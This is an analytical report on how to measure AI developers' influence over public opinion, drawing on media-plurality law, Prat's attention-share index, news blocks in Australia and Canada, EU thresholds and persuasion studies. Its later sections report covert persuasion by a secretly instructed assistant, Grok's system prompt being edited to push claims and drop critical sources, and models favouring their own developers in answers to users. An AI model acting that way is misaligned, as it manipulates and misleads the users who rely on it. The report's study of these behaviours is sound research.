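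Birhane and colleagues counted instances of capture reported in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and private meetings to shaping public debate, and searched for them by hand in 100 articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of the law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications.

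The count is useful as a catalogue of tactics that researchers can look for in a particular case. It does not measure how much capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. An article about a company's lobbying adds to the total whether or not the lobbying worked. Some instances do not involve influence over a regulator, since a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily captured the agency that enforces it. The total also depends on what journalists cover, so it would rise if Reuters doubled its reporting on AI lobbying, even if companies behaved as before.

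Carpenter's standard requires studying a set of decisions rather than news stories. A researcher could list every AI rule that an agency considered over several years, including those it dropped, and have people who do not know the companies' positions score each outcome against a public-interest benchmark fixed in advance. The researcher could then test whether outcomes moved away from that benchmark more often when developers lobbied. Because developers choose which rules to fight, the test should compare rules that would have cost them similar amounts.

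## Measuring a developer's share of the public's attention

A company can also affect politics through what voters read, watch and ask. Media law has treated this as a separate kind of power for decades, because influence over opinion doesn't follow revenue. For example, a newspaper that loses money can still help decide an election. Some of the tools regulators built for newspapers and television also suit AI assistants, meaning chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines.

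### How media law measures influence over opinion

In 2017 two authorities reviewed 21st Century Fox's bid to buy all of Sky, a European television company with its own news channel. Rupert Murdoch's family controlled Fox, as well as *The Times* and *The Sun*. The European Commission looked at competition, including access to films and channels, and cleared the deal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at whether too few people would control the news, and found that the deal could be expected to harm the public interest. The economist Andrea Prat describes the case in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The CMA recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox sold Sky News, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky in 2018.

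The CMA relied on share of references, which is calculated from surveys by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom asks people which news sources they use and how often. Each source a person uses counts as one reference, weighted by frequency, and a company's share is its references divided by the total for all companies. In the 2016 survey of 2,894 people, Sky had about 6 per cent and Murdoch's News Corp about 3 per cent. Together they would have ranked third, behind the BBC and ITN. The CMA was less worried about the BBC and ITN, because the BBC has a duty of impartiality and ITN supplies three channels with separate editors. British law sets no threshold, so the CMA had to judge whether a combined share of roughly 10 per cent was too much.

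German regulators must presume that a private television company has dominant power over opinion once its channels attract 30 per cent of all viewing over a year, or 25 per cent if the company also dominates a related media market. The rule counts every minute of viewing equally, whether people are watching football or news.

No company has reached 30 per cent on television alone, and the hardest case involved a broadcaster below that level. The publisher Axel Springer, which owns the tabloid *Bild*, tried to buy ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22 per cent of viewing. Germany's media concentration commission converted the reach of Springer's newspapers, magazines and websites into an equivalent television audience, calculated a combined share of about 42 per cent and refused the deal in January 2006. Nearly half of that share came from the commission's own conversion rates, so the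 refusal depended on a judgement about how many newspaper readers equal one viewer. Germany's highest administrative court ruled in 2014 that the refusal had been unlawful.

The United States tried to set such rates in advance. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced a Diversity Index, which gave television a weight of 33.8 per cent, newspapers and weeklies 28.8, radio 24.9 and the internet 12.5. Within a city, every outlet of one type counted equally, so each of five radio stations got a fifth of 24.9, or 4.98 per cent. The FCC added up each owner's weights and calculated an HHI from the totals. It used the results to decide which kinds of cross-media merger to allow.

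A federal appeals court rejected the index in 2004, in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The judges accepted the aim of combining different media but found "several irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". Equal weights meant that a community college's television station counted for more than the *New York Times* and its radio station combined. The FCC had also given the internet too much weight, because many local news sites belonged to newspapers and broadcasters it had already counted. The merger limits didn't follow from the index either, since they would have allowed some mergers that raised it more than others they banned.

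The court's point about the internet also applies to AI assistants. An assistant that summarizes a newspaper's report adds no new reporting, so counting it as an independent voice would make the news look more diverse than it is. But the assistant chooses which reports to summarize, so leaving it out would ignore its developer's influence.

The most recent of these tools is the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025. It requires every EU country to assess how large media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any competition review. Officials must consider the merger's effect on public opinion, the online environment, the companies' other interests, and whether the businesses could survive without the merger. The Act sets no percentage. It covers mergers involving a media company or an online platform that provides access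 to media content. EU law defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, a definition that fits a chatbot's private answers badly. Britain also extended its media-merger rules to online news publishers in 2025.

Neither change limits how large an AI assistant may grow. ChatGPT became a source of news without buying a newspaper, so authorities that review only mergers would have had no reason to examine it. Carragher and Carley (2026) write in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* that no media regulator holds AI systems accountable for their effect on media concentration. This is slightly overstated, because German media authorities supervise search engines and similar intermediaries and forbid them to discriminate systematically between news providers. But those rules do not limit the size of an intermediary's audience.

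Prat's essay explains that the number of media owners matters even if none of them has a political agenda, because a politician who wants to suppress a damaging story must compensate every outlet that agrees not to run it. Silencing the press therefore costs more when it has more independent owners. If most voters relied on three AI assistants, a government would have to win over only three companies.

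### Attention share

Suppose outlet A has ten readers who each give it a tenth of their attention, and outlet B has two readers who use nothing else. A's reach, the number of people who use it at all, is five times B's. But A gets 10 × 0.1 = 1 reader's worth of attention and B gets 2 × 1 = 2, so A gets half as much attention as B.

Share of references would instead rank A above B. If A's readers each use ten sources equally often, they supply 100 references, ten of them to A. B's readers supply two, both to B. A's share is 10 / 102, or about 10 per cent, and B's is 2 / 102, or about 2 per cent. People who follow many sources count most in this measure because they supply most of the references, although each source has little influence on them.

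Attention share avoids the problem by giving every person the same total weight. For each person, a researcher divides the time spent on one source by the time spent on all news sources, which gives a fraction a between 0 and 1. The source's attention share is the average of these fractions over all n people, including those who never use it:

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Among the twelve readers, outlet A's attention share is 1 / 12, or 8.3 per cent, and outlet B's is 2 / 12, or 16.7 per cent. In a larger example from Prat's essay, a country of 20 million people has two television channels with 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers use no other source, while the second's also read newspapers or websites. The channels have equal ratings, but their attention shares are 50 per cent and 18.75 per cent.

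The calculation needs a table with a row for each person and a column for each source. The table has to cover television, print, radio and the internet, because data from one medium can't show what else a person follows. Kennedy and Prat (2019) built such tables from an online survey that the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, ran in 36 countries in 2017. They entered 1 if a person had used a source in the past week and 0 otherwise. The survey didn't record how long people spent on each source, so they divided each person's attention equally among the sources that person used. They then grouped sources by owner. In every country, at least one organization had an attention share of 8 per cent or more, according to Columbia Business School.

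### How far an owner could swing an election

*Media Power* (Prat 2018) defines a media company's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would have if reporting had been unbiased. This is close to Dahl's definition. Because nobody knows how voters would react to a determined attempt to manipulate them, Prat calculates the most an owner could achieve.

The model describes an election between two candidates, one better than the other. A fraction σ > 1/2 of true news items favours the better candidate. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one item and votes for the candidate it favours. If reporting is honest, the better candidate gets a share σ of the vote and wins by a margin of σ − (1 − σ) = 2σ − 1.

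Now let an owner whose outlets have attention share A publish only items that favour the worse candidate. The item that a voter remembers comes from an honest outlet with probability 1 − A, and it then favours the better candidate with probability σ. The better candidate's vote falls to (1 − A)σ and drops below one half if σ is less than 1 / (2(1 − A)). Putting that value of σ into the margin gives the largest lead that the owner can overturn:

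Π = A / (1 − A)

The index Π reaches its maximum of 1 when an owner's share of attention, A, is one half, because such an owner can win any election. An owner with 20 per cent of attention has Π = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the better candidate would have won by 62.5 to 37.5 under honest reporting, a lead of 25 points, this owner's bias cuts that candidate's vote to 0.8 × 62.5 = 50 per cent, a tie. For the two outlets above, Π is 0.09 for outlet A and 0.20 for outlet B.

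The result depends on strong assumptions. The first is that the owner cares only about winning this election and doesn't mind losing money or reputation. The second is that voters don't suspect the bias or switch to another source, although some Italian viewers did switch when Silvio Berlusconi's government influenced state television. The third is that all other outlets report honestly, so no rival owner pushes the other way. The last is that equal time with any source is equally informative, whether it is television or a newspaper.

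The assumption about memory can make the index either too high or too low. If voters remember many items and compare them, the owner has to mislead the voter in the middle, and an owner who reaches fewer than half of all voters has no power. If some groups of voters remember one item and others remember many, the owner can have more power than the simple formula suggests. In the 2015 working version of *Media Power*, Prat calculated this worst case with American data and got values about twice as high. The ranking of companies hardly changed, so the simple formula is adequate for comparing companies, but its absolute values are less reliable.

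Prat used data on news habits in 2012 to calculate an index of 0.22 for News Corp, then the owner of Fox News, 0.15 for Comcast and 0.12 for Time Warner. News Corp's index corresponds to a lead of 22 points, and almost every presidential election has been decided by less. Yet the usual concentration indices for American radio, television stations and daily newspapers were 545, 253 and 191, far below the level that worries competition authorities, because those industries had many companies even though most Americans followed few of them.

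If only a fraction m of voters take biased news at face value, the index becomes mA / (1 − mA). Prat estimated m from a study of Fox News's arrival on cable networks, which found that it raised the Republican vote by at most 0.7 percentage points. This implied that m was about 8.5 per cent, which reduced the estimated chance that News Corp could swing a presidential election to about 9 per cent. Another study of Fox implied an effect at least six times as large. The index therefore depends as much on m as on the attention share, and m can't be found by measuring attention alone.

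### Applying the measure to AI assistants

An estimate of AI developers' share of public attention starts with how many people they reach. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries it surveys used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Use was highest in the youngest group, at 17 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the oldest.

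American figures are higher because the questions are looser. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of adults in an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Another 20 per cent did so rarely and 65 per cent never. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) gives 19 per cent at least sometimes. Press Gazette reports that the Reuters Institute's weekly measure had stopped rising in the United States and Britain. An analyst who mixed these measures could find either rapid growth or a plateau.

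A developer's measured share of attention also depends on what counts as news. In nine countries, 38 per cent of people had used generative AI to get information of any kind in the past week (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Only 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Prat's measure concerns political news, so the 38 per cent figure is too broad. The 8 per cent figure may be too narrow, because a person can form a view of a party from an answer about hospital waiting times.

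Estimating attention from reach requires knowing what other news sources these people use. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), again using the Reuters Institute's data, reports that social media and video networks reach 54 per cent of people with news, and that adding chatbots raises the total only to 56 per cent. So about eight in ten people who get news from chatbots also get it from social media or video. If people divide their attention equally among their sources, those eight give chatbots at most half of it. Even if the other two use nothing else, chatbots can have at most (8 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 6 per cent of the population's news attention.

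The true figure is probably much lower. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 per cent use chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of those who look at the news once a day. If the average chatbot user has six sources including the chatbot, the attention share is 10 / 6, or about 1.7 per cent. Questions that allow only one answer also produce low figures. In Pew's August survey, 1 per cent of Americans preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. In an earlier Pew poll, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1 per cent turned to a chatbot first when news broke, compared with 36 per cent who turned to a favourite news organization and 28 per cent who turned to a search engine.

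These figures cover all chatbots and must be divided among developers. ChatGPT was well ahead in general use in 2025, when 22 per cent of people in six countries used it weekly, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). If it received 60 per cent of the attention that people give to chatbots for news, OpenAI's attention share would be between 1.0 and 3.6 per cent, and Prat's index would be between 0.010 and 0.037. OpenAI could then overturn a lead of at most one to four points, and only if its users believed everything ChatGPT told them. If 8.5 per cent of them did, the upper figure would fall to 0.3 points.

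| What the calculation needs | What the published figures provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets news from assistants | Weekly use by country and age | News use of assistants built into search engines, phones and other products |
| What else each person uses | Averages, and the overlap with social media | The full list of sources for each chatbot user |
| Time spent on each source | Words such as "often" and "sometimes" | Minutes, or a share of all news use |
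| Which assistant | Shares of general use in 2025 | Shares of news use |

The list of sources is the easiest gap to fill, because the Reuters Institute asks the same people about chatbots and about other news. Anyone with the individual answers could repeat Kennedy and Prat's calculation with chatbots included. The largest gap concerns Google. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults in the August survey came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed 2026) finds that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. Multiplying the two figures would not show how many people get news from the summaries, because many summaries have nothing to do with news, and the Reuters Institute notes that Google holds them back for some breaking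 stories.

Suppose, however, that people spend 20 per cent of their news attention on search, and a quarter of that on AI summaries. The summaries would then have an attention share of 5 per cent, about three times the central estimate for all chatbots together. Google's share would be much higher still if the analyst also counted its ordinary search results and YouTube, which 24 per cent of people use for news. A survey question about "chatbots" could therefore make OpenAI look like the AI company with the largest share of news attention when Google's is far larger.

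When an assistant summarizes a newspaper's article, researchers must also decide whether to credit the reader's attention to the assistant or the newspaper. In the Reuters Institute's figures for 27 countries, 9 per cent of people say they use chatbots for news and 4 per cent of people say they always or often click through to the original, so more than half of chatbot news users seldom or only sometimes do. Prat counted Google News as a separate source, reasoning that an aggregator free to change its algorithm could bias the news as an owner could, but urged great caution in comparing platforms with edited outlets. Researchers could reasonably calculate the share twice, crediting all the time spent on summaries first to the assistant and then to the publishers it cites.

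Attention share could rise faster than reach. Prat's data showed that older people, low earners and people without a college education tend to follow fewer sources, while today's chatbot users are mostly young or keen on news. If chatbots gain another 10 per cent of the population, and the newcomers each have just one other source, reach doubles from 10 to 20 per cent but attention share quadruples from 1.7 to 6.7 per cent.

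### Concentration among the outlets that assistants cite

Assistants also affect how attention is spread among news outlets. Carragher and Carley listed 9,761 news sites and their owners, mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They compared the HHI of web traffic in 77 countries with the HHI of citations in AI answers. The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company that records which sites AI systems cite when answering common search questions. The table shows the median ratio across countries, first with each outlet counted separately and then with outlets grouped by owner.

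| System | Citations compared with traffic, by outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

A ratio above 1 means a system spreads its citations less evenly than readers spread their visits. If four outlets have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of traffic, the HHI is 3,000. If an assistant gives them 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of its citations, the HHI is 4,250 and the ratio is 1.42. Some of the excess may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

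These ratios measure concentration among the outlets cited, not the assistant's own share of attention. An assistant with a thousand users that always cited one newspaper would score the maximum of 10,000, though it would hardly matter. One that answered every question about the news in the country and cited a hundred outlets equally would score 100, though its attention share would be close to 100 per cent. Carragher and Carley removed search engines, social networks and news aggregators from their list, so the companies that run the assistants have no share in their index. Removing large platforms cut the American HHI to a quarter of its previous value.

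The same limit applies to their comparison of a media merger with AI search. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised the index for the United States by 9.9 per cent. The index would rise by 33.3 per cent if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. But by the estimate they quote, people click only about one AI citation link in twenty. Most of the attention would therefore stay on Google's page, and the index would miss the largest change in who informs the public.

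The results show that AI assistants favour some outlets for reasons other than traffic. The outlet that AI systems cite most is also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, and the systems' rankings of outlets are more alike than their shared link to traffic would predict. In Britain, the BBC has 40 per cent of the news traffic in the data, but *Revealed*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. Publishers have some influence over what assistants cite, and the BBC has blocked OpenAI's web crawler since 2023.

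The findings on state media are less certain. In a separate set of real users' questions, assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic when people asked in the language of the outlets' country. Russia and China account for most of the difference, and a test that gave each of ten countries equal weight found no significant effect. The Ahrefs data, which use English questions, also show no preference for state media.

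### Counting owners instead of outlets

All these measures depend on who counts as one source. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) traced the owners of online news outlets in the United States, Canada and eight European countries. They focused on 4,578 sites where at least a quarter of the stories covered politics. Concentration was mostly low to moderate. Measured by site, the HHI was between 200 and 1,400 in most of the countries, but 2,000 in Britain and 2,600 in Poland.

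Grouping sites by immediate owner raised the figures somewhat. Grouping them by ultimate owner, the person or body at the end of the chain of shareholdings, lowered them again, to 1,000 or less in eight of the ten countries, because many chains end in dozens of small investors who each hold a small stake in several outlets. Carragher and Carley found that grouping by owner raised the HHI by about 30 per cent in the median country, but they traced ownership only as far as the company or family that Wikipedia lists.

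News outlets with the same owner cover more of the same events than other outlets do. Matter and Widmer scored each pair of outlets from 0 to 1 by how much they covered the same events. Pairs with the same immediate owner averaged 0.42, and other pairs averaged 0.04. To check whether owners simply buy outlets that are already alike, they compared the same pairs in 2020 and 2023, and found that similarity was 0.33 higher when a pair shared an owner. Pairs that later came under one owner had not been becoming more alike beforehand.

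Some of this happens because an owner saves money by running one article on many sites. That explanation fits the choice of events, where common ownership had a large effect on both political and non-political news. It fits tone less well, because common ownership was associated with similar tone about twice as strongly for political events as for others. This suggests that some owners also impose a political line. However, ownership did not vary randomly in the study, so an owner who bought outlets in order to merge their newsrooms would produce part of the same pattern.

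For AI assistants, the equivalent mistake would be to count ten apps as ten voices when one company's model writes all their answers. Grouping apps by model developer corrects this, but it can overstate the developer's influence, because the company that runs an app may decide which sources the model sees. Microsoft's Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, yet its citations are more concentrated than ChatGPT's. An analyst can therefore calculate attention shares twice, by the company that runs the product and by the company that built the model. If OpenAI's share is 1 per cent by the first count and 3 per cent by the second, the extra 2 percentage points are attention it can influence only through the model, while another company controls the instructions and the search results.

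## Measuring control over what people are shown and how far it changes minds

Attention share sets a ceiling on a firm's influence over opinion. Prat's index, for example, assumes that an owner can publish whatever it likes and that readers believe it. How close a firm comes to that ceiling depends on control, which is how freely it can change what its users see, and effect, which is how far a given change moves their opinions or votes. Most evidence about control comes from social media platforms that removed a whole category of content overnight, while most evidence about effect comes from experiments with chatbots.

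### News blocks in Australia and Canada

In February 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, which would let the government force Facebook and Google to negotiate payments to news publishers, with an arbitrator setting the price if talks failed. On 18 February Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform. The block also affected the pages of health departments and emergency services, which Facebook called a mistake. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook agreed to restore news. The amendments required ministers to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it, and to give the platform notice. Facebook and Google signed deals, and for years afterwards the government did not apply the code to either company.

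The order of events fits Dahl's conditions, since Facebook acted first and was negotiating directly with ministers. It is less clear how much the block changed the outcome, because Google had threatened in January to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and some of the concessions might have come anyway. The block was also too short to show whether Australians would have changed how they followed the news.

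The data from Canada are better. Its Online News Act, passed in June 2023, also required platforms to pay publishers, and Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users on 1 August. The Media Ecosystem Observatory (2024), a Canadian research group, found that a year later news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms. Their total engagement fell by 43 per cent, according to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body. If engagement on other platforms did not change, Facebook and Instagram had accounted for about half of the total (0.43 / 0.85 = 0.51).

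An earlier study by the same group covered Facebook posts from June to December 2023. Nieman Lab, Harvard's journalism site, reports that the sample included 987 news outlets, 183 other pages (such as those of politicians and campaign groups) and 589 political and community groups. National outlets lost about 64 per cent of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85 per cent, but engagement with the political pages and groups did not change, according to Pixel Envy's *Preliminary Findings on the Effects of Meta's News Ban in Canada*. Meta had removed journalism from political discussion on its platform without reducing that discussion, and the researchers found no loss of engagement for Meta.

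*Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024), a report on the first year of Meta's news ban in Canada, estimates that Canadians viewed 11 million fewer news items a day, or roughly one fewer for every four people, and finds no sign that they made up the difference on other platforms. The report's French edition, *Vieilles nouvelles, nouvelle réalité* (2024), adds that 212 of 713 local outlets stopped posting on social media and that only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the ban. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* objects that the report has no data on traffic to the outlets' own websites and apps. Some readers may therefore have gone directly to those.

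Meta's control was strong but incomplete, since 36 per cent of its Canadian users still came across news through workarounds. In *When Journalism is Turned Off*, Parker, Park and colleagues report that six months into the ban, about a third of Canadians said they still used Facebook or Instagram for political and current affairs information. Researchers can record the same four things for any firm: how much of the targeted content disappeared, how many users found it anyway, how many knew about the change and how many left because of it.

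By blocking news, Meta avoided the payments it objected to, because the Act covers only platforms that carry news. A count of changes to the law would score the block at zero, since Parliament did not amend the Act to bring news back. Google, which had threatened its own block, agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. A researcher measuring what a block achieved therefore has to track the costs the firm wanted to avoid as well as changes to the law.

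### What a developer can change in an assistant

An AI developer can change what people read without removing anything by editing an assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that begin every conversation and that users usually don't see. One edit affects every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's assistant, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the prompt. In another case, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that someone had changed the prompt to exclude sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Finke and Casper, 2026, *Corporate Loyalty*).

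These incidents show that a developer, or even one employee, can quickly change how an assistant treats a particular topic. Changing its general outlook seems harder. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok leaned left more often than not when the Washington Post put political questions to leading assistants, although xAI markets it as an alternative to left-leaning rivals. A slant that the developer doesn't want is evidence that its control over the assistant's outlook is limited.

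Some countries' laws also limit developers' control over what people are shown. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that Chinese rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover transparency and systemic risk but not political content.

### The EU's thresholds

Two EU laws use numerical thresholds to decide which online services are important enough to need stricter rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers harmful content and risks to society, sets stricter duties for very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which aims to keep digital markets open to competitors, places its strictest duties on gatekeepers, firms whose services others must use to reach an audience. The Commission presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it meets all three of the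 DMA's tests.

| Test | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: very large platform or search engine | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Reach |
| DMA: significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states | Economic size |
| DMA: important gateway | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU | Reach, and how many businesses rely on the service |
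| DMA: lasting position | The gateway numbers in each of the last three years | Durability |

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a firm can contest the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a firm below the thresholds after an investigation. The DMA thresholds combine reach with money and market position. The Digital Services Act (DSA) threshold, 45 million users or about a tenth of the EU's population, measures only reach. Neither law's thresholds measure how freely a firm can change what people see or how much that affects them. Under the DSA threshold, a clothing marketplace and an assistant that answers questions about elections are equally large if they have the same number of users.

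The laws impose different duties on the firms they cover. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above similar ones from competitors. A very large platform must assess and reduce the risks it poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things. The DSA is therefore closer to a test of political power, although it uses reach alone to decide which firms to examine.

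On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, three and a half times the threshold for designation. They note that many ChatGPT conversations never search the web, and that the Commission has not settled how far the duties extend to those. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to its search engine.

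The European Commission has not named ChatGPT a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Act's list of covered services leaves out generative AI as such, but it includes search engines, which Vermeulen and Lemoine see as a possible route to designation. OpenAI's valuation is far above the €75 billion threshold, but it reported fewer than 45 million EU search users as late as spring 2025. It therefore could not complete three years above that user threshold before the end of 2027, so an earlier designation would need an investigation.

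How the laws treat other assistants depends on whether their developers build them into another service. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Google's AI summaries appear inside Google Search, which the Commission has designated under both laws. A stand-alone assistant with 44 million users would have no extra duties under the DSA, even if all of them used it to decide how to vote.

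The DSA may also help measure control, because it will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society, including risks to media pluralism. Such data could show how often people ask about politics and which sources the answers cite.

### How much one persuasive conversation changes minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The measured effect is the difference in average final agreement between the participants who discussed the policy and the control group.

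The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. None of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

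The AI had an advantage because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. People's views tended to shift more in conversations with more checkable factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were false.

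In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers, so AI's advantage held when real money was involved.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer that wanted to influence an election this way would need to hold the conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them.

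Control over models also matters in these contests when campaigns use them to persuade voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies supplying the best systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If both sides in a referendum rely on the same model, its refusal to write for one side could matter as much as a slanted answer.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

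All of these participants had agreed to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant tries to persuade people who are using it for something else. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

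One group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks. A second used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A third used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers chose this issue partly because few people hold firm views on it, so their minds should have been easy to change.

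They translated the results into a hypothetical ballot on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved votes by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and one open conversation moved them by 21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on the ballot isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A more sensitive index of three questions showed a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

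The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 13 or so that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the two studies use different units. A ballot counts only people who switch between opposing and supporting a policy. On Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points out of a possible 4, or about 12 per cent of the scale, which is close to Hackenburg and colleagues' British result.

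Covert persuasion had little effect partly because it rarely happened. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the second group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. The assistant's arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity does not fully explain the small effect, though, because people whose earlier chats suggested more openings got over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

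People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A developer that pushed harder would probably lose more users.

The experiment could underestimate how much a determined developer can change people's opinions. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a developer can also train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. The experiment could also overestimate this influence, because participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and opinions on most election issues are firmer than those on basic income.

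### Whether assistants favour their makers

The experiments estimate what a developer could achieve if it tried. Audits of existing assistants can show whether their answers already favour a developer. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of the companies' models about them, using 25 kinds of question. Other models then scored how favourably each answer treated the company.

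Comparing raw scores would mislead, because some companies' scandals are worse than others' and some models are more favourable to every company. The researchers' statistical model corrects for both. As a simplified example, suppose a developer's model scores 0.60 on stories about its own company and 0.40 on stories about other companies, a gap of 0.20. If other companies' models score 0.50 and 0.45 on the same two sets, then 0.05 of the gap reflects the stories themselves. The remaining 0.15 is the developer's partiality, on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism.

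The real figures were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Those for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero and not statistically significant. One question was whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. After a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting data, a DeepSeek model was asked this about DeepSeek. It answered no and added that OpenAI was itself facing lawsuits over copyrighted data.

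In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed only the company named in a question. In one test, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. In another test, a user with a better-paid but less interesting job offer asked for research on whether to accept it. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15 per cent when Anthropic was the current employer, a difference that a user who saw only one answer could not have detected.

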